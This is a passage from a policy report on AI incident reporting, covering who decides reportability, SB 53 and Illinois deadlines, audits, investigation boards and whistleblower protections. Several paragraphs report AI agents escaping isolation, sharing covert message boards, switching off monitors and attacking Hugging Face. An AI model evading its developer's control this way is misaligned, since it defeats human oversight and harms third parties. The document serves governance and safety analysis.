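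The limit of one is a judgement, and a regulator might reasonably choose two for harms as severe as the release of a biological weapon. Counting safeguards also treats them as equal, but three flimsy filters can be worse than one well-built barrier, and a developer could pad its list with safeguards that exist mainly on paper. The testing requirement makes this harder, though someone outside the company would need to be able to check the results. A developer with only one safeguard would be below the limit on an ordinary day, which would be inconvenient for the developer but useful for a regulator to know.

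Counting the remaining safeguards works only for dangers that somebody listed in advance, and AI agents have repeatedly found routes that their developers did not expect. Few developers would have listed a message board shared by supposedly isolated agents. The reactor rule covers unlisted dangers by requiring a report of any unanalysed condition that significantly degrades safety. An AI rule could likewise require a report when an agent gets past a safeguard by a route the developer had not listed, however many other safeguards remain, because the developer can no longer be sure that its count is right.

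## Who decides that an event must be reported

After an AI agent escapes, someone has to count the remaining safeguards and decide whether the monitor would have worked and whether two defences shared a password. Under the American state laws, that person works for the company that would have to file the report. A legislature can leave the decision with the developer, assign it to employees who did not run the project, or give it to an outside body. It can also list reportable events in such detail that little is left to decide.

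### When the developer decides alone

The arguments for letting the developer decide are about knowledge, speed and secrecy. The developer holds the logs and employs the people who built the model, while an outsider might need days just to learn how the test environment worked. A description of an unrepaired flaw also helps attackers, so the company has a good reason to limit who sees it. The FDA accepts a similar argument about knowledge when it lets a drug company judge whether its product caused a reaction.

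*The First 72 Hours After a Frontier AI Incident*, a discussion forum post, accepts that the lab will have the fastest access to technical evidence. But it argues that commercial, political and reputational pressure will push the lab towards a hasty conclusion, and may make it a poor judge of its own evidence. The post recommends that the lab initially separate its observations from its interpretation, and that it not certify its own findings, even within the first day.

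Separating the description of an event from the decision that it must be reported addresses much of the case for developer discretion. The developer's knowledge and speed are good reasons to have it describe the event, but weaker reasons to let it decide whether the event must be reported. The need for secrecy is a reason to choose a recipient that can keep the report confidential.

The worst feature of this arrangement is that a company can wrongly decide not to report an event and leave no record of the decision. California's emergency office can question only the reports it receives. The reporting section of SB 53, which Counsel Stack reproduces in full, doesn't require a developer to record why it decided that an event fell below the threshold. A short signed note for each event the developer decides not to report would take little effort, and an auditor or a court could later compare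 it with the logs.

### Moving the decision away from the project team

In biology, the 2014 policy on research of concern, the lawful but easily misused work described earlier, required three decisions in sequence. Scientists referred any project involving a listed microbe to a university committee called an institutional review entity. The committee, excluding any members who worked on the project, decided whether it was research of concern. The university then notified the funding agency, which had to approve the plan for reducing the risk.

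The committee knew enough biology to understand the project and had less reason than the scientist to want it approved, though it still had some, because universities also depend on grants. The funding agency had an interest too, since it had chosen to pay for the research. But their interests differed, and a scientist who wanted to play down a risk had to persuade both the committee and the agency.

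AI companies have parts of a similar chain. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had incident response plans with escalation thresholds, named response leads and staff on call. The institute, which published this answer in *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), found no information on a serious-incident reporting framework at Google DeepMind. OpenAI's plans involve its research, engineering, safety, legal, communications and policy teams. Lawyers and communications staff can help write an accurate notice, but they should not be able to veto sending it, because their jobs also include limiting the company's liability and embarrassment.

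An internal committee also depends on being told about events. In late May 2026, one team at OpenAI saw agents getting around their isolation, and even a committee with excellent judgment would have made no difference if nobody had told it. The duty to refer events to the committee therefore has to be broader than the duty to report them outside the company, and engineers should be able to apply it without guessing what the committee will think.

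### Giving the facts and the cause to different people

In drug trials, the doctor running a trial site and the drug company share the decision. The doctor must tell the company about a serious event even if the doctor thinks the drug did not cause it. The company cannot overrule the doctor's view that an event is serious, but its view of the cause prevails over the doctor's.

The company can still get the cause wrong, and it has a financial reason to do so. But by then a doctor, and usually a hospital, has a record of the event. The company cannot conceal the event by not investigating it, and an inspector can compare the company's conclusion with the doctor's account.

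In AI, the people running a test could take the trial doctor's role and record whether an agent had reached a forbidden network or switched off a monitor. The company's safety group would not be able to change that entry, but it would judge how the event happened and how much danger remained. This division would be weaker than in medicine because test engineers usually work for the developer, whereas most trial doctors do not work for the company paying for the trial. It would work better when an outside evaluator runs the test, or when the owner of an affected server can report separately to the same regulator.

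### Letting an outside body decide

An outside body can make this decision if companies must send it the facts of a broad class of events and let it grade them, as in European aviation. Companies then don't have to assess whether an event is material or poses a catastrophic risk. Because the outside body sees cases from several companies, it can also notice when an escape that one developer regards as a freak accident has happened elsewhere.

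Such a body needs enough people who understand the systems. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) identifies this problem in a proposal to make developers submit models for testing by CAISI, the federal government's centre for evaluating AI, before release. CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if the tests ran past a deadline. The institute concludes that the requirement would bind developers only as far as CAISI's capacity allowed. An office that grades incidents would have the same problem. If it took two months to read a report, the developer's own view of the event would prevail in practice.

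An outside body also needs good information to decide well. California's office concluded that the Hugging Face breach was below the state's threshold, and it was probably right under the wording of SB 53. The office had the facts in that case, and the weakness was in the rule. In the less public cases, the office would first have had to find out that something had happened.

### Listing the events so that little remains to decide

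The operator of a nuclear plant can often report an event without holding a meeting, because it is clear whether a reactor has tripped. An AI reporting rule could require almost as little judgment for some events. If an agent connects to an address outside an approved list, the monitoring software could notify the regulator automatically, so no manager would have to choose between the company's interest and the regulator's.

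When reportable events are set out in a list, whoever writes the list decides what must be reported, and has to decide before the event. That can take years, as American cybersecurity shows. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 gives operators of services such as power and water 72 hours to report once they reasonably believe a covered incident has occurred. Yet the Institute for Security and Technology wrote in June 2026 that, four years after the law passed, there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. It expects the phrase "critical safety incident" to cause similar trouble in AI.

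A specific list can also leave out important events. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI industry body, warns that people often confuse information sharing, incident reporting and incident response, and that this produces mechanisms too broad to act on or too narrow for meaningful oversight. The nuclear rule addresses the gaps by also covering plant behaviour that the operator does not understand. Such a clause reintroduces judgement, but leaves it to the person in the control room who is puzzled by the behaviour and is probably the right person to decide.

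### A clock that starts with the company's own conclusion

The choice of decision-maker also affects timing, because many reporting deadlines are counted from the date of a decision. For example, a rule that the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023 requires a company with public shareholders to disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that the incident is material. Whether it is material depends on how a reasonable investor would regard its effect on the company. If the company takes a month to decide, the disclosure can come more than a month after the breach.

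The SEC knew that companies might stall, so it required them to judge materiality "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident. It gave examples of conduct that would break this rule:

- deferring a board committee's meeting beyond the time it normally takes to convene;
- extending the company's internal deadlines for assessing how severe an incident is;
- changing the criteria for telling managers about an incident, or adding steps, in order to delay the decision.

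A company also isn't allowed to wait until it knows the full extent of a breach before deciding whether it must report it. If thieves have taken a large amount of especially important data, the company may already know enough to decide. These examples would apply well to AI, where a developer could otherwise spend weeks on reruns before admitting that an agent had broken into something.

The SEC originally proposed that companies decide "as soon as reasonably practicable". It softened the wording after commenters objected that companies would have to draw conclusions from too little information. It also refused to replace judgement with a financial threshold, because an incident such as the theft of a small but sensitive set of records can be material without crossing one.

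Many companies appear to disclose cybersecurity incidents quickly but avoid concluding that they are material. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) counted 41 companies that had disclosed a new incident since April 2024. Only 15 used the SEC form's item for material incidents, and the other 26 used a general item for voluntary disclosures. Debevoise & Plimpton's *Lessons Learned* (2025) explains that the SEC's staff encourages companies to use a different item when an incident is immaterial or when they have not yet decided whether it is material. If a company later decides that the incident is material, it has four business days to file again under the item for material incidents.

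Among the 26 companies that had used the stricter item by 11 February 2025, the median time from detection to disclosure was 4.5 business days and the average was 7.88. That is reasonably fast, and it is evidence against the view that companies always exploit this kind of deadline. But the figures cover only companies that found an incident material, so they cannot show how many incidents stayed undisclosed because a company decided they were not material or never reached a decision.

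The separate item for undecided cases is worth copying, and the state AI laws lack one. California's reporting form must include "the reasons the incident qualifies as a critical safety incident", so a developer that is unsure whether an incident qualifies has to argue that it does in order to file. A box for precautionary notices, with the drug rule's assurance that a report is not an admission, would let a company report an incident before deciding whether it qualifies.

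The SEC's deadline is a poor model for safety reports. The SEC set it to inform investors about a company's finances and prospects, and contrasted this with the confidential system under the 2022 Act, which is meant to help the government respond quickly to threats. The owner of a server that an agent is still attacking needs a warning sooner than an investor, who can usually wait for the company to work out what a breach will cost. The SEC allowed for this by confirming that a company may warn other companies and the government before deciding whether an incident is material.

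Two other parts of the securities rule do transfer to AI, and one is how it handles secrecy. The company may leave out technical details that would impede its response, but only the Attorney General can find, in writing, that national security requires delaying disclosure. The delay can last up to 30 days, and the Attorney General can extend it by another 30 and, in extraordinary circumstances, by a final 60.

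The SEC's definition of an incident includes "a series of related unauthorized occurrences", so a company can't avoid disclosure by treating one campaign as many small intrusions. The SEC dropped a broader proposal to add up individually immaterial incidents, because companies would have had to track every minor event to see whether the total had become material. An AI rule needs the narrower version, which counts related events together. OpenAI's agents left a note in May, built message boards and attacked Hugging Face in July. A developer that assessed each step separately could have found every step before the attack unremarkable.

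### "Discovering" and "reasonable belief"

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. Illinois gives a developer 72 hours after it learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has occurred. Under the Illinois wording, a regulator can look at the evidence the developer had on a given day and ask what a reasonable person would have concluded. California's wording leaves room for the developer to say that it had discovered an escape but not yet an incident as the Act defines it.

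Suppose that on Monday 5 April 2027 an agent gets out of a test and disrupts a hospital's computers, which leads to a patient being injured. Assume that everyone later accepts this as a loss of control that caused bodily injury, so it qualifies in both states. At noon on 7 April an engineer sees in the logs that the agent reached the hospital's network. At noon on 9 April the hospital calls to describe the outage and the injury. On 23 April the developer's investigators confirm that the agent caused the outage, and on 26 April a committee of executives decides that the event is material.

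| Rule, and how one reads it | Clock starts | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois: enough facts for a reasonable belief | 9 April, with the hospital's call | 12 April |
| California, if the developer discovers the incident by learning of the escape | 7 April | 22 April |
| California, if it must also know of the injury | 9 April | 24 April |
| California, if it must have confirmed the cause | 23 April | 8 May |
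| Four business days from a finding of materiality, as in the securities rule | 26 April | 30 April |

The Illinois report is due 10 days before the earliest possible California deadline and 26 days before the latest. Of those 26 days, 12 arise because Illinois allows 72 hours to report and California allows 15 days, and the other 14 because California's reporting period starts later. California's deadline can vary by up to 16 days depending on how "discovering" is read. A developer could also dispute the Illinois date, for example by arguing that the hospital's call did not establish the cause of the outage. That argument would be difficult to make once the company's own logs showed its agent in the hospital's network.

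Neither wording settles whose knowledge counts. If the engineer tells nobody on 7 April, the company may argue that it learned nothing until an executive did. The federal rule on breaches of health records, which the SEC compared with its own, gives a healthcare provider up to 60 days from discovery to notify patients. It treats a breach as discovered on the first day that any member of the workforce other than the culprit knows of it, or would have known with reasonable diligence. An AI law with that definition would give companies a reason to ensure that engineers report bad news. The diligence standard would also stop a developer from postponing the deadline by leaving its logs unread.

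### What auditors and investigators can compel

From 2028, Illinois will require annual audits of large developers, giving an outsider a right to see how they manage these decisions. The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published under the Act. It may require the auditor to work on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

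Law firms describe the audit's scope differently. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says it covers compliance with the whole Act, which would include the duty to report incidents. Morrison Foerster ties it to the Act's framework requirements. The narrower reading fits the text better, at least in the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which confines the audit to the section on safety frameworks. The same amendment would let a federal law replace the Illinois one only if the federal law also required audits of incident reporting, which the Illinois audit would not cover under the narrower reading.

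Even on the narrow reading, the auditor must assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. Latham & Watkins suggest these controls could include documented procedures for escalating incidents and oversight by a board committee. They also expect few firms to qualify at first, since financial auditors may know little about AI safety and AI safety researchers may never have conducted an audit.

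An annual audit comes too late for an incident that is still developing. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose reviews triggered by serious incidents, in addition to periodic audits and automated monitoring. They argue that outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", given how that has gone in other industries. They also grade audits on four levels, by how much confidence the findings deserve. Only at the highest level could an auditor rule out significant deception by the company, and they say the top two levels are not yet feasible. A clean audit therefore cannot yet prove that a company has reported everything.

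To keep auditors honest, Brundage and colleagues want disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry, and a body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Their model is the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

Developers can also invite investigators after an incident, as OpenAI did with staff from METR and Redwood Research after the attack on Hugging Face. The invited team could examine a great deal very quickly, and it published unflattering findings about the company. But it had no legal right to see any documents. OpenAI could have refused the visit, and a developer that expects an embarrassing result probably would refuse.

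In aviation, a permanent body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates crashes and can subpoena testimony and documents. It cannot fine anyone, and Congress has barred the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which makes cooperation less risky. Researchers, including some at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, have published detailed proposals for compulsory AI incident reporting, but no American law has created an investigation board for AI. The AI Incident Database lists roughly 1,600 incidents, but its operators cannot compel anyone to answer questions about them.

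The United States tried a similar board for cybersecurity, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Department of Homeland Security set up in 2022 under an executive order. In 2024 the board published a detailed account of how intruders had got into Microsoft's email service and which of the company's failures had let them in. Its investigation showed that the aviation method can work on digital incidents, at least when the company cooperates. The board had no subpoena power, so it had to rely on that cooperation. In January 2025 the department dismissed the board's members while they were investigating Salt Typhoon, a series of intrusions into telephone companies. By July 2026 nobody had re-established the board.

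That history is a reason to create an AI board by statute. A later Congress could still abolish the board or withhold its funding, but a department could not end an investigation with a memo. The FRONTIER Act would not create such a board. It would let the Commerce Department suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, but its reporting provisions include no power to demand documents about an incident. The largest developers, roughly five companies, would have to hire licensed verification organisations, which would have 72 hours to refer a catastrophic risk to the department.

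| Body | When it acts | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| California's Office of Emergency Services | After a developer or member of the public reports | Nothing beyond the report itself, under SB 53's reporting section |
| California's Attorney General | On suspicion of a violation | Documents, by subpoena |
| EU AI Office | At its own initiative | Information from providers, backed by fines |
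| Illinois auditor, from 2028 | Every year | All materials reasonably necessary, though the developer may forbid copying |
| Investigators whom a developer invites | After an incident, if the developer agrees | Nothing |
| Cyber Safety Review Board, 2022 to 2025 | After a major cyber incident | Nothing |
| National Transportation Safety Board | After a transport accident | Testimony and documents, by subpoena |

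### Triage and verification in California

California's emergency office could be the outside body that decides whether an event must be reported, but it first needs a way to sort the information it receives. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer, lists triage of incident information among the early design choices that will shape how the state manages AI risk for years. The report proposes trusting companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, and giving public bodies the means to check it. It recommends that California strengthen its network of evaluators and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

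While the threshold stays where it is, the office will receive only reports of injuries and proven increases in catastrophic risk, and staff can read each one in full. If the legislature restores the triggers it removed in 2025, the office will need to prioritize reports. It could ask first whether anyone is still in danger, and then whether other developers are likely to have the same flaw. Staff can answer both questions before anyone knows whether the event broke a law or even met the definition.

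Verifying a report is harder, because the office can review it but SB 53's reporting section gives the office no way to obtain the underlying logs. The Attorney General can issue subpoenas, but a company that receives one will expect a lawsuit and answer defensively. Letting the office request only the records of a reported event, with no power to punish, would better suit the "trust but verify" approach.

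The office would also need people who understand those records, and such people are scarce. One of the Carnegie report's writers has since joined the emergency office, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI. Long waiting periods between such jobs would protect the office's independence but would also keep out many of the people able to do the work.

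## When an employee thinks a lawful risk should be disclosed

When a developer decides that an event needs no report, its own employees are best placed to disagree. But an engineer who goes to a regulator risks being fired, and perhaps sued for breaking a confidentiality agreement. The law forbids employers to retaliate for some reports, called protected disclosures. Whistleblower law protects people who report on their employer, unlike aviation's confidential system, which protects pilots who admit their own mistakes. Most whistleblower law covers only reports of suspected lawbreaking, so it gives little help to someone worried about a lawful danger.

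### California's general law and its gap

California's main whistleblower statute covers employees in every industry. It lets them take information to a government agency, a supervisor or a colleague with power to investigate if they have "reasonable cause to believe" that the information discloses a breach of a statute, rule or regulation (Counsel Stack, *California § 1102.5*). According to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, the statute does not protect someone who reports a serious danger to the public that breaks no law.

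The employee does not have to be right about the breach. An engineer who reasonably but mistakenly thinks a release was illegal can therefore report it safely, but a better-informed colleague cannot if they know the release was legal and only think it dangerous.

Bommasani and colleagues wrote in their report for the governor, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, that a company could create a risk without breaking any law, for example by releasing a model without following its own safety policy. They suggested that lawmakers consider protecting a wider range of reports, perhaps using the idea of "good faith" reporting from cybersecurity.

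SB 53 has since closed part of this gap indirectly. A large frontier developer must now comply with its own published safety framework, so breaking a promise in that framework is a violation that any employee can report under the general statute. The same applies to a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk. However, a vague framework gives employees fewer violations to report.

### The "right to warn" letter of 2024

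AI company employees complained about this gap before SB 53. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, most from OpenAI, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was inadequate because it focused on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. OpenAI had just faced criticism over exit agreements that threatened former employees' equity if they disparaged the company.

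The letter asked AI companies to make four commitments:

- not to use contracts to stop people criticising the company over risks;
- to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
- to support a culture of open criticism;
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

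SB 53 made parts of the first two requests law the following year. It did not adopt the last one, which is the hardest for a company to accept because rivals and attackers would see the information as well as the public.

### Which employees and dangers SB 53 covers

SB 53 protects some reports of danger even if nobody has broken a law, but only when a "covered employee" makes them. This is someone whose job includes judging, controlling or responding to the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI considers it unclear who qualifies. The definition could be read broadly enough to include everyone who works on information security, since they help prevent the theft of model weights, or narrowly enough to include only the people on a safety team who deal with catastrophic risks.

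The text that AGORA reproduces gives some support to the broad reading. The whistleblower chapter has its own definition of a critical safety incident, which includes a theft of model weights that causes only property loss. The company has to report such a theft only if it causes death or bodily injury. An employee whose job is to prevent costly thefts therefore has a good claim to be covered.

The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, and that the danger results from a catastrophic risk. The Act's usual definition of catastrophic risk applies, with its threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. LawAI notes that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not qualify, nor would hundreds of deaths across separate incidents. New York's general whistleblower law, by contrast,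 can cover a danger to one person.

Employees need reasonable grounds to believe there is a foreseeable and material risk, but they do not have to prove it. Luskin (2025) therefore slightly overstates the burden in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* by objecting that employees would have to show such a risk, not just a good-faith concern. But the grounds must support every part of the definition, including the scale of the harm, and few engineers can estimate how many people a flaw might kill.

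Even so, this protection covers events that the company may lawfully keep to itself. The OpenAI staff who saw agents getting around their isolation in late May 2026 saw no injury, so the company had no apparent duty to tell California. A covered employee on that team could have told the Attorney General if the evidence gave reasonable cause to fear a catastrophe. The way the agents evaded control fits the definition well, but the employee would have struggled to connect it to 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

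### Where a covered employee can take the concern

SB 53 protects a covered employee's report to any of these recipients:

- the Attorney General;
- a federal authority;
- a person with authority over the employee;
- another covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem.

The Act does not define "federal authority", and both Luskin and LawAI doubt that it clearly includes members of Congress. Luskin also finds it unclear whether "Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. It almost certainly means California's, because the Act requires that office to publish an annual summary of employees' reports.

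The list omits the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the company's own incident reports. Any employee may report a suspected violation to that office under the general statute, but a covered employee who wants to report a lawful danger must go elsewhere. This is a poor arrangement because the warning goes to the Attorney General, whose main job is enforcing the law. LawAI observes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law. The list also leaves out journalists and outside researchers, even when the danger is imminent.

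Large frontier developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. They must update the reporting employee monthly on the investigation and share reports and responses with their officers and directors at least quarterly, except for any officer or director whom the report accuses. The quarterly updates would help with the failure described earlier, in which one team sees a problem but the company's leaders do not hear about it.

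LawAI points out that an employee may use the channel on a good-faith belief, but the ban on retaliation requires reasonable cause. Someone with a sincere but poorly supported worry could therefore use the channel as the Act intends, lose their anonymity and have no claim under the Act if the company retaliates. Losing anonymity is a real risk because few people know the details of any one test, and the Act does not expressly forbid a company to look for the person who made a report.

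An employee who suffers retaliation has a fairly strong position in court. The employee must show that the report more likely than not contributed to the company's action. The company must then produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. A court can order temporary relief, which stays in force during an appeal, and can award legal fees. The state's penalty for retaliation is comparatively weak. LawAI puts it at up to $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for a large developer that fails to report an incident.

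### The contractors California dropped

Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed eligibility for protection and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. The September 2025 amendments removed contractors from coverage. As a result, according to the committee's analysis, outside auditors and red-teamers (people hired to attack a model and find its weaknesses) have no protection under the Act.

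This is a serious omission, because AI companies often hire outsiders for this work. An independent tester may find a danger that nobody at the company wants to hear about, and the company can end the contract without giving a reason. LawAI suggests that a contractor who works full-time for one company for a long period might persuade a court to treat them as an employee, but that argument would be of little help to a specialist hired for three weeks.

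### Illinois and Connecticut

The whistleblower section of Illinois's SB 315 copies California's tests for which employees are covered, what counts as a danger and what the employee must believe. It adds the state's emergency management agency as a recipient, so an employee can report a lawful danger to the same agency that receives the company's incident reports. Like California's law, it excludes contractors, but it omits California's rules on the burden of proof, temporary relief and legal fees. SB 315 sets no civil penalty for retaliation and creates no private right to sue.

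An Illinois engineer would usually be better protected under the state's general Whistleblower Act, which the Illinois General Assembly reprinted with SB 315. It covers any employee who has a "good faith belief" that an employer's activity, policy or practice poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. The Act sets no minimum number of deaths, and the employee does not have to work on safety. The employee can tell a government or law enforcement agency, a supervisor, a principal officer or a board member.

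SB 315 also adds a clause to the general Act that protects good-faith disclosures of SB 315 violations. Unlike the Act's clauses on dangers and other violations, this clause does not specify who must receive the disclosure. An employee could argue that it protects reporting a violation to a newspaper, but it does not cover lawful dangers.

Connecticut requires no incident reports from frontier developers, but since 1 October 2026 it has restricted retaliation against their employees. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes two protected groups: whistleblowers as existing Connecticut law defines them, and employees whose duties cover catastrophic risks and who have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must have an anonymous reporting channel by 1 January 2027.

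As summarised in Davis Polk's *Connecticut's AI legislation* (2026), Connecticut's definition of catastrophic risk is narrower than California's. It covers help with weapons, and serious crimes or cyberattacks without human oversight, but does not list evading the developer's control. An employee who feared only that a model would escape its developer's control might therefore have no protection. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1,000 per violation, which is trivial for a frontier developer, but a court order to stop retaliation could matter more.

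### British law and the word "likely"

British law has protected workers who warn about danger since 1999. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, as amended in 1998, a worker's disclosure can qualify for protection if the worker reasonably believes that it is in the public interest and tends to show that someone's health or safety "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered". Breach of a legal obligation is a separate ground, so the worker does not need to allege that anyone broke the law. The protection also covers some contractors and agency staff.

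The conditions become stricter as the information goes further from the employer. A worker who tells the employer needs only the basic reasonable belief. A worker who goes to an official body on a published list must also reasonably believe that the matter falls within its remit and that the information is substantially true. A worker who tells a journalist must generally meet further conditions, including that they are not acting for personal gain and that going public is reasonable in the circumstances. They must usually have raised the matter already, or have good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up.

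The word "likely" may exclude some serious AI risks. In *Kraus v Penna*, a case about breaches of legal obligations, the Employment Appeal Tribunal read it as meaning more probable than not. If a tribunal applied that reading to danger, a worker who reasonably believed that a model had a 5% chance of causing a disaster might fail the test, even though most people would want to know about that risk. The Illinois wording, "substantial and specific danger", suits such risks better because a small chance of a very large harm can be a substantial danger.

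### The federal bill

The main federal proposal is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa introduced with five colleagues from both parties on 15 May 2025. Whistleblower Network News' *Congress Introduces “Urgently Needed” AI Whistleblower Bill* notes that workers in nuclear power and aviation have federal protections specific to their industries, while AI workers do not.

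The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect people who disclose a violation of law or a failure to respond to a substantial danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). The bill has no casualty threshold. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, and would require good faith rather than proof that anyone broke the law (Luskin, *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*).

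Under the bill described in Congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), an employee could complain of retaliation to the Department of Labor and sue in federal court if the department did not act. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay, and employers could not use a contract to make workers give up these rights. The bill would also override private arbitration agreements, which SB 53 permits. Arbitration can keep both the retaliation and the underlying danger out of public view.

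The bill has made little progress. The Senate referred it to the Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions Committee on the day it was introduced, and Legisletter's *S. 1792* (2025) still listed it there in June 2026. A House version, H.R. 3460, has the same text. Both will lapse unless Congress passes them before its current two-year term ends in early January 2027.

### A safety test that ends early

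Suppose a large frontier developer plans ten days of tests to find out whether a new model can give expert-level help with making a biological weapon. Managers stop the tests after four days to meet a launch date, and the company releases the model. The company promised an assessment in its safety framework but did not specify how long it would last, and it accurately describes the four days of tests in its public report. Nobody has broken a rule, but an engineer thinks the authorities should know the tests were cut short.

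The answer depends heavily on what the four days of tests found. If the results were unremarkable, the engineer knows that the company has not tested the model enough, but does not know that the model is dangerous. If the model was completing difficult steps when the managers stopped the tests, the engineer has evidence of a specific danger. The table gives the likely answer in each situation, assuming the law in question covers the engineer's job.

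| Law and reporter | Unremarkable results | Alarming results | Protected recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's general statute, any employee | No | No | None, without a suspected violation |
| SB 53, engineer on the testing team | Probably not | Probably | Attorney General; federal authority; supervisor; covered colleague who can investigate |
| SB 53, engineer with no role in managing these risks | No | No | None, without a suspected violation |
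| SB 53, outside contractor | No | No | None |
| Illinois SB 315 from 2027, engineer on the testing team | Probably not | Probably | Same as SB 53, plus the emergency management agency |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act, any employee | Possibly | Yes, if in good faith | Government or law enforcement agency; supervisor; officer; board member |
| New York's general law, employees and some contractors | Possibly | Probably | Supervisor or public body |
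| British law, employees and some contractors | Possibly | Depends on the meaning of "likely" | Employer; listed official body; others under strict conditions |
| Federal bill, if enacted | Possibly | Probably | Regulators; supervisors |

If the framework had promised ten days of tests, stopping after four would violate California's SB 53, and any employee could report it to a government agency. Without that promise, an engineer outside the testing team who is fired for reporting the danger might still sue for wrongful dismissal under the state's common law. Luskin considers this an important protection, but the engineer would have to win the case after losing the job.

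The case also shows a weakness in laws that protect employees only if they have evidence of danger. The earlier a company stops testing, the less evidence its employees have and the weaker their protection. Lawmakers could fix this by protecting employees who report in good faith that a developer has skipped or shortened a planned test for catastrophic risk. Such a report is easy to check against the company's records, and the engineer would not have to predict how many people might die.

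### Leaks and grievances

Business groups oppose broad protection for reports of danger. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations told legislators that SB 53's danger test was inherently subjective, that researchers often disagree about what is risky, and that companies need a clear line to know which reports the law protects. They also argued that existing law was enough, citing a state statute on unsafe working conditions and the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The argument about existing law is weak, because the state statute mainly concerns workers' own safety and Sarbanes-Oxley mainly concerns fraud against shareholders.

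The worry about subjectivity is more serious. A low standard of belief could encourage employees to present a lost argument about a launch as a public danger, or to file a report because they expect to be dismissed. British workers once used the country's whistleblower law for complaints about their own employment contracts, and Parliament added the public-interest requirement in 2013 largely to stop this.

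The harm a mistaken report does depends on who receives it. If an engineer mistakenly tells a newspaper that a model is dangerous, the company may lose its secrets and its reputation. If the engineer tells California's Attorney General instead, competitors learn nothing, because SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests. The state must also strongly consider trade secrets and security before passing reports to other officials, and must anonymise its annual summary. Letting employees report on a low standard of belief therefore creates much less risk of a leak if they can report only to a short list of confidential recipients.

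This containment is imperfect because the Attorney General may forward a report to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, and each new reader could leak it. The employee's identity could also become known. LawAI says that the external channels do not guarantee confidentiality, which is slightly too pessimistic. A covered employee may use the Attorney General's hotline, whose staff must keep the caller's identity confidential, but only during their initial review.

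Confidentiality also doesn't stop employees from filing reports out of grievance. The company still has to investigate a bad report, and it may hesitate to dismiss an employee who performs poorly but has filed one. SB 53 limits this problem by requiring the employee to show that the report contributed to the dismissal, and its temporary court orders do not prevent discipline for unrelated conduct. American legislators could also copy a British safeguard. A tribunal there can reduce a worker's compensation by up to 25% if the worker made the disclosure in bad faith, but the worker does not lose protection altogether, so the law still protects an honest employee who reports a danger and also dislikes the boss.

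Good faith is therefore a reasonable standard for reports to a supervisor, an internal channel or a confidential government office. An employee who goes to the press should have stronger grounds and, except in an emergency, should have tried a confidential route first. No one knows how many weak reports a good-faith standard would produce at AI companies. From 1 January 2027, California's Attorney General must publish an annual summary of covered employees' reports, but California uses the stricter standard of reasonable cause.

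## Setting the threshold: missed events against useless reports

A reporting threshold can fail because companies may leave important events unreported, or because they may send so many trivial reports that the recipient overlooks the important ones. Lowering the threshold brings in more reports of important events but usually more trivial ones too, so whoever sets it has to decide how many useless reports to accept for each useful one.

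### When a report is worth its cost

A company should report an event when

p × B > C

An event is worth reporting when p × B ≥ C, where p is the probability that the event reveals a hazard somebody can reduce, B is the benefit of acting on that hazard, and C is the burden of writing and reading the report. The lowest probability that justifies a report is therefore C ÷ B.

The probability p is the chance that the event has exposed a problem that can still be fixed, such as a hole in sandbox software that several developers use, not the chance of a disaster. A break-in through a hole that everyone has since closed has a low p even if it did damage, although a regulator may still want to hear about it for accountability.

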